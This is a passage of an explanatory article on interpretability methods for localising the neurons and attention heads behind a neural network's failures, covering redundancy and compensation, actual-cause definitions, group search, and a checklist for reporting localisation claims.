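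The effect of patching B depends on the direction. Patching its value from a successful run into a failing one changes nothing, so the effect is 0, but patching its value from a failing run into a successful one has an effect of 1. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour et al., 2026) calls the difference, 0 − 1 = −1, an interaction effect. It is negative here because C makes B's contribution redundant. The paper proves that the interaction disappears if the rest of the network responds linearly, and that its maximum possible size shrinks as the two inputs' activations get closer together.

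They measured it in GPT-2 Small on the earlier task of choosing between Mary and John. Patching one head's normal output into a run on an altered prompt raised the right name's lead by 2.58, but replacing that head's output in a normal run lowered the lead by only 0.29. The two methods' rankings of all heads had a rank correlation of 0.996 for a grammar task in which the paired prompts differed by one word, but only 0.15 for the names task in GPT-2 Medium, where the prompts were less similar.

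Exact copies like B and C may be rare. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that redundant units usually each add something measurable. Mueller advises ablating a unit where it is active and also activating it where it isn't, which covers both cases.

### Units that compensate for an ablation

Redundancy can also be hidden until we intervene. In GPT-2 Small, three "name mover" heads write the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three reduced the correct name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits (a logit is a token's score before the model converts it to a probability). Eight backup heads, which Wang and colleagues had identified earlier, roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the backups as well did 1.9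 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same effect in a model with 7 billion parameters. When they ablated attention layer 18 on factual prompts, layer 20 increased its contribution. Later MLP blocks, which normally push the leading answer down, pushed it down less. The model was trained without dropout, so training with missing units can't explain the effect. For most layers and prompts, ablating a layer changed the output by less than that layer's direct contribution.

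Newer measurements suggest that the amount of compensation depends on the model's size. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) tested six Pythia models on the names task, removing from each a set of heads that together contributed 0.5 logits to the right name's lead. In the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network added back about 0.55 logits, so the lead grew slightly. In the largest, with 12 billion, the lead still fell by about 0.38 logits.

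One reason is that the smallest model has heads that lower the right name's logit by about 1.1, compared with 0.2 in the largest. When the signal for the name weakens, these heads subtract less. This makes ablation look more trustworthy in larger models, but the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, is small by current standards and still compensated. In a second test on that model, removing a contribution of 0.85 logits produced a drop of only 0.58. When Gupta and colleagues stopped selected backup heads from adjusting, the drop grew to 0.88.

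It may be misleading to call this repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as they judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal from these neurons and measured how much each later unit then contributed:

E(λ) = own + γλ

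Here λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the neurons favour neither answer, and −1 when they carry the signal for the opposite answer. Of the 81 units, 68 had a reliable slope, and straight lines predicted their contributions at intermediate values of λ fairly well. For 52 of them γ was negative, so they contributed more as the main signal weakened. By contrast, if a backup switched on only after damage, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. On this account, the same coupling operates in every ordinary run and after an ablation. The evidence comes mainly from one task with a one-word answer.

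These experiments all concern correct answers. The same couplings could keep a failure going after we have removed a unit that was producing it.

### Actual causes

The average causal effect describes runs in general, while blame concerns a failure that has already happened. The traditional test for blame is whether the failure would have occurred without the suspected cause. This test can give the wrong answer, as it does for Network D and in a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Because the bottle would have broken anyway, the test wrongly implies that Suzy's throw didn't break it.

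Halpern and Pearl proposed a definition of "actual cause" in 2001 that handles such cases. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. In both versions, a set of variables X with values x is an actual cause of a failure if:

1. X really had the values x, and the failure really happened.
2. For some other values of X, the failure doesn't happen while we hold a chosen set of other variables, W, fixed.
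3. No smaller part of X meets the second condition.

The versions differ in which values we may fix W to. The original allows values that W didn't have in the actual run, but adds a condition to rule out false causes such as Billy's throw. The 2015 version allows only the values W did have. Billy's rock never hit the bottle, so we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw. Without her throw the bottle doesn't break, so her throw is a cause.

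Now we consider a failing run of network D and treat the input as given. Under the original definition, we may set C to 0. The failure then depends on B, so B is a cause, and so is C by the same argument. Under the 2015 version, C has to stay at 1 when we change B alone, and that change does not prevent the failure. Changing C alone doesn't either, but changing both does, so the pair is the cause and each unit is part of it. Both versions find the two units that ablating one at a time would miss.

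Backup heads are more like Billy's rock, because they contribute less while the name movers are working. Philosophers call this preemption. Applying the 2015 definition means removing the name movers while holding the backups at their ordinary outputs. When Gong and colleagues did this, the correct name's lead fell by a further 0.57 logits. In network D, holding C at its ordinary value doesn't help, because C is already 1.

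In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) objects that the 2015 definition makes one person's causal role depend on what another person might have done. In the paper's example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. Under the definition, Julie is a cause of Bob's death and Jane isn't, because removing Julie's dose would have saved him. But if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, Jane becomes part of the cause too.

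With ablation, the blame can also depend on which value replaces a unit's output. Suppose two units output 0.5 and 1, and the network fails when their sum is 1 or more. Setting the second unit to zero prevents the failure, but setting the first to zero doesn't, so under zero ablation the blame falls on the second unit alone. Now suppose the units' average outputs are 0.2 and 0.5. Replacing either output with its average leaves the sum at 1 or more, while replacing both lowers it to 0.7, so under mean ablation the blame falls on the pair.

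### Actual causes of software faults

Navaratnarajah, Dakhama and colleagues (2026), in *Causality-Based Fault Localization*, apply the definition to programs with a tool called SoftRex. An intervention here is a small change to the code, such as replacing a number or deleting a statement. They start from a degree of responsibility,

1 / (|X| + |W|)

where |X| and |W| are the numbers of variables in the smallest cause that contains the element and in the set held fixed. In a failing run of network D, B and C would each get 1/2. In Q, B would get 1 and C would get 0.

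Finding the smallest cause is impractical in a real program, so SoftRex tries a sample of changes and gives each code element the highest value of

responsibility × share of passing tests that still pass / (1 + λ × size of change)

The constant λ controls the penalty for large changes. A change that makes the failing test fail differently, perhaps with another error message, receives partial credit of at most 0.5.

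Navaratnarajah and colleagues tested the score on 827 faults from Defects4J. The best competing method was BLMu, which also changes the code and reruns the tests.

| Score | Faults ranked first | Faults in the top ten | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility alone | 50 | 284 | 45.9 |
| With the penalty for broken tests | 75 | 311 | 47.6 |
| With both penalties (full SoftRex) | 103 | 301 | 48.1 |
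| BLMu | 89 | 270 | 45.6 |

SoftRex's full score did better than BLMu at the top of the list but slightly worse on average rank. Responsibility alone ranked far fewer faults first than BLMu did, so much of SoftRex's lead comes from the two penalties, which aren't part of the definition of an actual cause. UniVal's much higher top-ten count isn't comparable, because UniVal searched only the classes that contained the fault.

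This experiment also provides little evidence about overdetermined failures, because all the methods used the same set of single-line changes, which gave SoftRex hardly any combined changes to evaluate. A second experiment used SoftRex's own search, which changes larger blocks and then subdivides them. It needed 2.6 times fewer changes, but the results were mixed. In the Math project it ranked seven faults first, compared with eight for the single-line changes. In Gson it ranked no faults in the top five, while the single-line changes ranked five there.

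The penalty for broken tests carries over easily to a network, and CRAFT's check for lost accuracy already serves the same purpose. The causal model fits a network less well because it can't represent one unit passing an error to another. It treats the code elements as independent inputs to the test result, with no arrows between them.

### Searching for groups of units

A set of n units has 2ⁿ subsets, which for the 1,152 heads of Hulu-Med 4B is a 347-digit number. Even testing every pair of heads would require 662,976 ablations. Running each ablation on the 391 questions that CRAFT used, at 0.2 seconds per pass, would take about 600 days in total.

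AID shortens the search by repairing many conditions at once. If a single condition among 1,024 is responsible, we can find it in ten tests by repairing half of them, checking whether the failure stops, and repeating this on the half that contains the cause. But Fariha and colleagues assume a single root cause and exclude failures with alternative causes. In network D, if B is in one half and C in the other, repairing either half leaves the failure in place, so the tests don't show which half to search next.

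Gong and colleagues instead start from a set of units they already suspect. They measure how much ablating each other unit changes the output, first with the suspected units intact and then with them removed, and rank the other units by how much this effect increases. The number of measurements grows only in proportion to the number of candidates. Starting from the three name movers, this method ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Agreement was much weaker in 12 tests on other groups of heads and tasks, where the average rank correlation with the heads' measured share of the repair was only 0.12.

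In network D, this method would find C immediately if we started from B. But B is hard to find because ablating it alone has no effect. Setting B to 1 in successful runs, as Mueller's advice implies, would reveal it.

Another option is to score whole groups from the start. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports an experiment on induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. Ablating the five strongest heads removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of this ability, depending on the model. In Pythia-2.8B, ablating the whole community of connected heads removed 97.1%, while ablating the same number of heads outside it removed only 2.9%. However, the community contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, so the result narrows the search by only about half.

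Nor can we work out a group's effect from its members' scores. For two units or groups, Vaidyanathan and colleagues write

effect of ablating both = effect of A + effect of B + interaction

In the failing runs of network D, this is 1 = 0 + 0 + 1. The interaction can also be negative, in which case a larger group may have a smaller effect. On the names task, replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the known circuit lowered the right name's lead by 4.75 logits, but replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help while the circuit is working and push towards the wrong name once it stops working.

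Recorded data may be more useful for proposing groups than for scoring them. For example, B and C have identical logs, which is a good reason to ablate them together. In GPT-2 Small, Gong and colleagues found that a ranking based on which heads are active together picked out the backups 93% of the time, almost as well as their own method. But removing the ranking's top eight heads along with the name movers reproduced the effect of removing the real backups less well than removing eight random heads did.

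## Checking and reporting a localisation claim

If a developer claims that one neuron in layer 20 makes a model get dates wrong, a reader can check the claim in the order the developer built it, starting with what counted as a failure and ending with what else changed along with the neuron. The order matters because later checks can't correct an early mistake. For example, if the failure score counts the wrong thing, even a careful experiment will find the wrong neuron.

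### The failure measure and the inputs

A localisation claim needs a rule for scoring each run and a description of where the inputs came from. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* asked a model each question ten times. It labelled the question "faithful" if all ten answers matched the reference answer and "hallucinated" if none did, and it dropped the rest. The labels are clean, but the results don't cover questions that the model sometimes gets right. The scoring rule also mixed different failures by treating a refusal as a wrong answer. A question that the model declined ten times counted as a hallucination, so a neuron that predicts refusal could pass for a hallucination neuron.

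If the claim relies on patching, the reader should also ask which inputs supplied the patched values. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) show why this matters in *MIB*, a benchmark for localisation methods, using a task where the model chooses between Mary and John. If the prompt that supplies the patched values replaces a name with a random one, the experiment measures how the model chooses between the right name and a random name, rather than how it produces the right name.

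### The units and the graph

For heads and neurons, the graph comes from the architecture, and the investigator can confirm a unit's parents by recomputing the unit's value from their values. For learned features, the investigator should name the dictionary, give its size, and explain how they found the graph's arrows.

When an algorithm picked the units, it is worth running it again on resampled data. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* did this five times for each of three sets of questions. It measured the overlap between two selections as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either, and the average was between 0.45 and 0.69. For two selections of ten neurons, an overlap of 0.47 means sharing about six. Of the 22 neurons in the original selections, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron that the algorithm had left out. When selected neurons are this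 similar to ones left out, the algorithm has found a group of similar neurons and picked a few more or less arbitrarily, so a claim about those particular neurons is too strong.

### The quantity estimated

Joshi and colleagues sort claims by the three rungs of Pearl's ladder of causation. Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher rung without added assumptions. The table applies the ladder to their refusal example.

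| Rung | Question | What a positive answer supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations predict whether the model refuses? | We can read refusal from this layer. |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | This layer affects refusal on the prompts tried. |
| Counterfactual | On a prompt where the model gave harmful help, what change to the activations would have made it refuse? | That change would have produced a refusal in that run. |

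Backdoor adjustment tries to answer a question about interventions, the second rung of Pearl's causal ladder, using observational data, which belongs to the first. What caused one particular failure is a counterfactual question, which is on the third rung.

In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the rung that the evidence supports with the rung that the wording implies for 186 claims. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence. They judged wording mainly by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, so the study measures possible overstatement rather than error. A common case is concluding that some units are *the* mechanism because patching them changes the behaviour, even though other units might play the same role.

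Joshi and colleagues also call counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems right for a concept such as honesty, but too pessimistic for a neuron or an attention head. We can rerun the same prompt with the same random numbers, change only that unit, and see whether the failure still happens. The network itself serves as the model of what would have happened. Which other units to hold fixed remains an open question, and we should state our choice when we blame a unit for a failure.

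### The adjustment set or the replacement value

An estimate from recorded data should come with a list of the adjustment variables, a list of the parents left out, and a measure of how well a classifier can predict the unit's state from the adjustment variables. Near-perfect prediction is a problem, and so is leaving out parents without estimating the bias this could cause.

For an intervention, the equivalent question is which value replaced the unit's own. Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested how much this choice affects comparisons between circuits of equal size in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026). They scored each circuit by replacing the signals from outside it and measuring how close the output stayed to the full model's. They then checked how often the circuit gave the right answer on 100 new prompts. For most tasks, they counted the full model's answer as the right one.

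Four automated search methods found the circuits in ordinary language models. When the replacement values came from other prompts, the circuit that did worse on the new prompts got the better score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. When the replacement values were zeros, this happened in 37.6% to 44.1% of pairs.

The problem is smaller than it looks from these numbers. The check on new prompts also used values from other prompts, so scores computed with zeros were bound to match it less often. And when the score with values from other prompts chose wrongly, the average loss was only one or two prompts in 100. The result is still a good reason to distrust a ranking that depends on one replacement value. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports several checks side by side because changing the replacement value can reverse the order of methods.

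### Random units and random networks

Interfering with any part of a network may change its failure rate, so the investigator should repeat the experiment on the same number of randomly chosen units from the same layers. CRAFT did this with random heads, and *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* also included this comparison.

| Model | Accuracy before | Selected neurons suppressed | Random neurons suppressed |
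|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.6% | 47.2% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B | 48.6% | 47.7% | 50.4% |

The paper's numbers are weak evidence that the selected neurons are special. In the first model, random neurons produced more than half of the fall that the selected neurons did. In the second, they changed accuracy by twice as much as the selected neurons, in the opposite direction. The paper nevertheless concludes that random neurons didn't reproduce the effect. Its significance test compared the selected neurons with no intervention, but the important comparison is with the random ones.

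Testing the units at the bottom of the ranking also helps. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) found that adjusting the least suspicious neurons could reduce accuracy without repairing the fault, while adjusting the most suspicious ones repaired most of it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing the whole network with a random one. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. When an analysis tests so many parts, some will pass by chance unless it corrects for the number of tests. Gemma 3 4B has 348,160 neurons of the kind studied above. If none were connected with failure, about 17,400 would still pass a test at the usual 5% level.

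The paper describes a simple test. We apply the same method to B networks with random weights and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The paper applied this test to BERT, training a classifier on each layer's activations to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Every classifier did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than classifiers trained on the same layer in 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT, because much of the information was already in the words and survived random processing.

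That experiment concerned what we can read from activations rather than what the activations do. A random network is also an awkward control for a rare failure, since it gets nearly everything wrong. Shuffling the labels, another control on the paper's list, suits failure rankings better. We keep the recorded activations, assign the failure labels to runs at random, and compute the ranking again. If the top score is about as high as before, the original ranking was probably noise. But shuffling can't detect confounding, because it destroys confounded associations along with real effects.

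### New inputs and harm to correct behaviour

Ranking thousands of units and reporting the best one usually overestimates that unit's effect, because its top ranking is partly due to chance. Choosing the unit on one set of inputs and measuring its effect on a separate set corrects this. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) screened five candidate sites in a pilot and then tested the best one against criteria fixed in advance. Patching that site restored a suppressed behaviour in at least half of cases and did clearly better than two controls, as the criteria required.

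New inputs should also differ in kind from the old ones. The private test set in *MIB* contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data. For hallucination neurons, no neuron was selected for all three sets of questions, and two of the sets had no selected neurons in common. An effect that changes sign between samples is also a bad result. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that one team found many connections between units whose effects changed sign, and improved its circuits by leaving those connections out.

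Finally, the investigator should measure what the intervention does to runs that were already correct. Without this check, a unit the model needs for everything can look like the source of one failure. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* didn't test other abilities and calls testing them the most important next step, since general damage could explain its results. An intervention can also cause narrower harm. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) describes earlier work in which removing the neurons behind one memorised text often affected the model's memory of other texts.

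### A unit that can't have an effect

Some estimates can be checked against a known answer. If all of a unit's outgoing weights are zero, nothing it computes reaches the rest of the network, so its effect on failure is exactly zero. If an estimate of that effect from recorded data differs from zero by more than sampling error, the estimate is biased.

To add such a unit, we choose a neuron with a high score and add a second neuron to the same block, with the same incoming weights but with outgoing weights of zero. The network's outputs stay the same, so the failure labels do too. We then log the new neuron and score it like any other.

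Because the two neurons have identical logs, any method that treats them alike must give them the same score. A nonzero score is wrong for the copy, though it may be right for the original. In network Q, where B alone determines the failure, a score of 1 is correct for B, but a disconnected copy of B would also get 1. The log alone therefore can't justify B's score, since the same log produces the wrong score for the copy.

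If we add noise by flipping each neuron's value independently at random and record the result, the copy's log will no longer match the original's. Adjusting for each neuron's value before its flip should then give the copy an effect of about zero and leave the original's effect intact.

A single copy doesn't show how large the bias typically is, so we could add a few hundred disconnected neurons with incoming weights taken from random neurons in the block. Their scores are what the method produces when the true effect is zero, and a real neuron's score should fall well outside their range. For an intervention, the control only tests the software, because setting a disconnected neuron to any value should leave the output exactly as it was.

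Disconnected parts also occur by accident. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) describes a real bug in Diffusers, a library for image-generating models. A function merged three layers into one for speed but left the originals in the model. Developers could still attach adapters to the old layers and train those adapters without an error message, but this didn't change the model's behaviour because the model no longer used those layers.

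### Planted faults and known circuits

A method that gave every unit a score of zero would pass the zero-weight control, so we also need a test with a real effect to find. We can damage a chosen unit, confirm that the network now fails, and see how highly the method ranks that unit. If it ranks the unit low, the method is unlikely to find faults in unknown locations.

Jahan and colleagues created 5,556 labelled runs by planting faults in seven transformers. The faults were mistakes in how a transformer is built or trained, such as a wrong attention mask. The researchers' tool detected whether a fault was present with an F1 score between 0.826 and 0.909. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faults found, and its maximum is 1.) The tool identifies the type of component at fault rather than a particular head or neuron. In a study with 21 developers, the share of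 correct repair choices rose from 57.1% to 83.3% when they had the tool.

Planted faults may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, compared planted faults with real bugs by checking whether the same test inputs exposed both. Faults planted in the data or code before training resembled real bugs more closely than changes to a finished network did. But a localisation test needs a fault in a known place, so we have to use the less realistic kind, such as a changed weight in a finished network. If we corrupt the training data instead, we don't know which units will learn the error.

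Other benchmarks use networks with a known mechanism instead of a known fault. Mueller and colleagues trained a small network to perform the names task using a circuit they had specified. They then measured how well various methods' scores separated the circuit's connections from the others. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random connection from the circuit scores higher than one outside it, so guessing should give about 0.5.

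They also tested the methods on ordinary models, whose true circuits are unknown. In these models, they kept only the highest-scoring connections and measured how far the model's preference for the right answer moved from its usual strength. They averaged this distance, which is ideally zero, over circuits of different sizes.

| Method | Known circuit, AUROC | GPT-2 Small, distance |
|---|---|---|
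| Averaged gradients (best on the known circuit) | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Simple attribution patching of connections | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Similarity of activations, no intervention | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Attribution patching of whole units | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Exact patching had the best distance on GPT-2 but did worse than random scores at finding the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran this slow method on too few examples, and that effects measured one at a time may not predict what happens when many connections change together. The random scores averaged 0.44 over three attempts instead of the expected 0.5, so small differences in that column may be noise.

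Arad and colleagues describe a 2025 shared task with ten submitted methods, eight of them for finding circuits. The best of the eight matched or slightly improved on earlier distances on several models, reaching 0.02 on GPT-2 Small and 0.01 on Qwen-2.5. But none of the eight has a score on the known circuit, so we can't tell whether they are better at finding the true mechanism.

In 2026, Geng and colleagues ran one search method 30 times on a small network with a known circuit. It returned 30 different circuits, all the same size as the true one, which averaged 100% agreement with the network's answers on new prompts. On another network, circuits from this method averaged 99.8% agreement, compared with 97.3% for the true circuit. These results suggest that reproducing a network's behaviour is poor evidence that a circuit is the one the network uses.

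All these circuits produce correct answers. For part of their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues removed every prompt that the model got wrong, and they mention explaining failures as a possible extension. A method's score on such benchmarks is therefore only indirect evidence that it can localise a failure.

### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu argued in May 2026 that interpretability papers rarely state what their causal conclusions depend on. They distinguish validation, which measures what changed when the researchers intervened, from identification, which is the argument for why that change points to one particular mechanism. For example, a large patching effect identifies a pathway only if the patch didn't activate a dormant one, and researchers can't tell whether it did from the size of the effect.

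In a first audit of ten papers, none had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five of the ten used a validation score to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions. A second audit of 30 papers also found no dedicated section. Between 19 and 26 of those papers substituted validation for identification, depending on how disagreements in the audit were resolved.

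The evidence behind these totals is limited. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them. In the larger audit of 30 papers, the two coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the venue. An abstract can't show whether the paper has a section on assumptions, so the result of that audit applies only to abstracts. Only the ten-paper audit covered the main text. The two coders also agreed in just 57% of cases on how well a paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu acknowledge most of these limits and say that their argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

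Some researchers ask authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if an assumption failed. This is reasonable, but how much authors need to report and test should depend on the claim. "Setting this neuron to its average reduced errors on these prompts" needs few assumptions because it only describes an experiment, while "This neuron is where the model confuses days with months" needs many more.

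### Is a useful repair enough?

A developer might reply that none of this matters if the repair works. CARE's repairs removed most of the failures it targeted, whether or not the selected neurons had caused them. Joshi and colleagues attribute a general version of this view to Nanda and colleagues, who proposed in 2025 that interpretability researchers choose measurable tasks related to their ultimate goal and judge methods by results on those tasks. Lin and Liu discuss a similar position, that the field is engineering rather than causal science, and answer that their requirements don't apply to engineers who make no causal claims.

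Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test task may not carry over to real use. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stopped working when someone rephrased the question, and classifiers of activations that failed on new kinds of data. In their view, a test is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail in real use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is more sympathetic to the practical view but points out that a usefulness test without a random control or a measure of uncertainty can still produce false discoveries. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them.

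The practical view seems right about repairs. If a change reduces failures on new inputs that resemble real use, and does little harm elsewhere, the developer has good reason to adopt it without knowing the cause. Even a well-identified effect wouldn't guarantee success on unfamiliar inputs, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, but the developer can use its stated assumptions to decide which inputs to test next. The practical argument also supports only the claim that the repair works, so it can't justify telling another team that the fault is in neuron 512 or that it is safe to leave the rest of the network alone.

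### A completed report

In this invented case, an assistant that books appointments sometimes reads 3/4 as 4 March when the user means 3 April. Its developers used logs to list candidate neurons, then tested the neurons by intervention.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Setting neuron 512 in layer 20 to its average value reduces wrong dates in English booking requests. This is a claim about an intervention. |
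| Failure and inputs | The booked date differs from the one the user confirmed. The team chose the neuron on 2,000 requests and tested it on 1,000 others. |
| Units and graph | Single MLP neurons, with parents read from the architecture. |
| Estimate from logs | With the neuron on, failures were 14 percentage points more common, after adjustment for request length and 40 earlier units. |
| Overlap | Poor. A classifier predicted the neuron's state from the adjustment set with 96% accuracy. |
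| Zero-weight control | Failed. A disconnected copy of the neuron also scored 14 points, so the team used the log only to list 100 candidates. |
| Planted faults | The damaged neuron was among the 100 candidates in 27 of 40 trials. |
| Effect of intervention | Wrong dates fell from 24% to 15%. The change fixed 110 requests and broke 20 (95% interval for the fall: 6.8 to 11.2 points). |
| Other replacement value | With the neuron's value from a request that spelled out the month, wrong dates fell to 16%. |
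| Random neurons | The team tested 99 others from layer 20, one at a time. The largest fall was 1 point. |
| New kinds of input | No clear benefit in German, where wrong dates went from 22% to 21%. |
| Harm | Accuracy on requests that spelled out the month fell from 98.0% to 97.6%. A general knowledge test showed no change. |
| Main assumption | The average value doesn't trigger unusual behaviour in later layers. The similar result with the other replacement value supports this. |
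| Not established | Whether the error begins in this neuron, and whether other neurons could produce it. The team didn't test neurons in pairs. |
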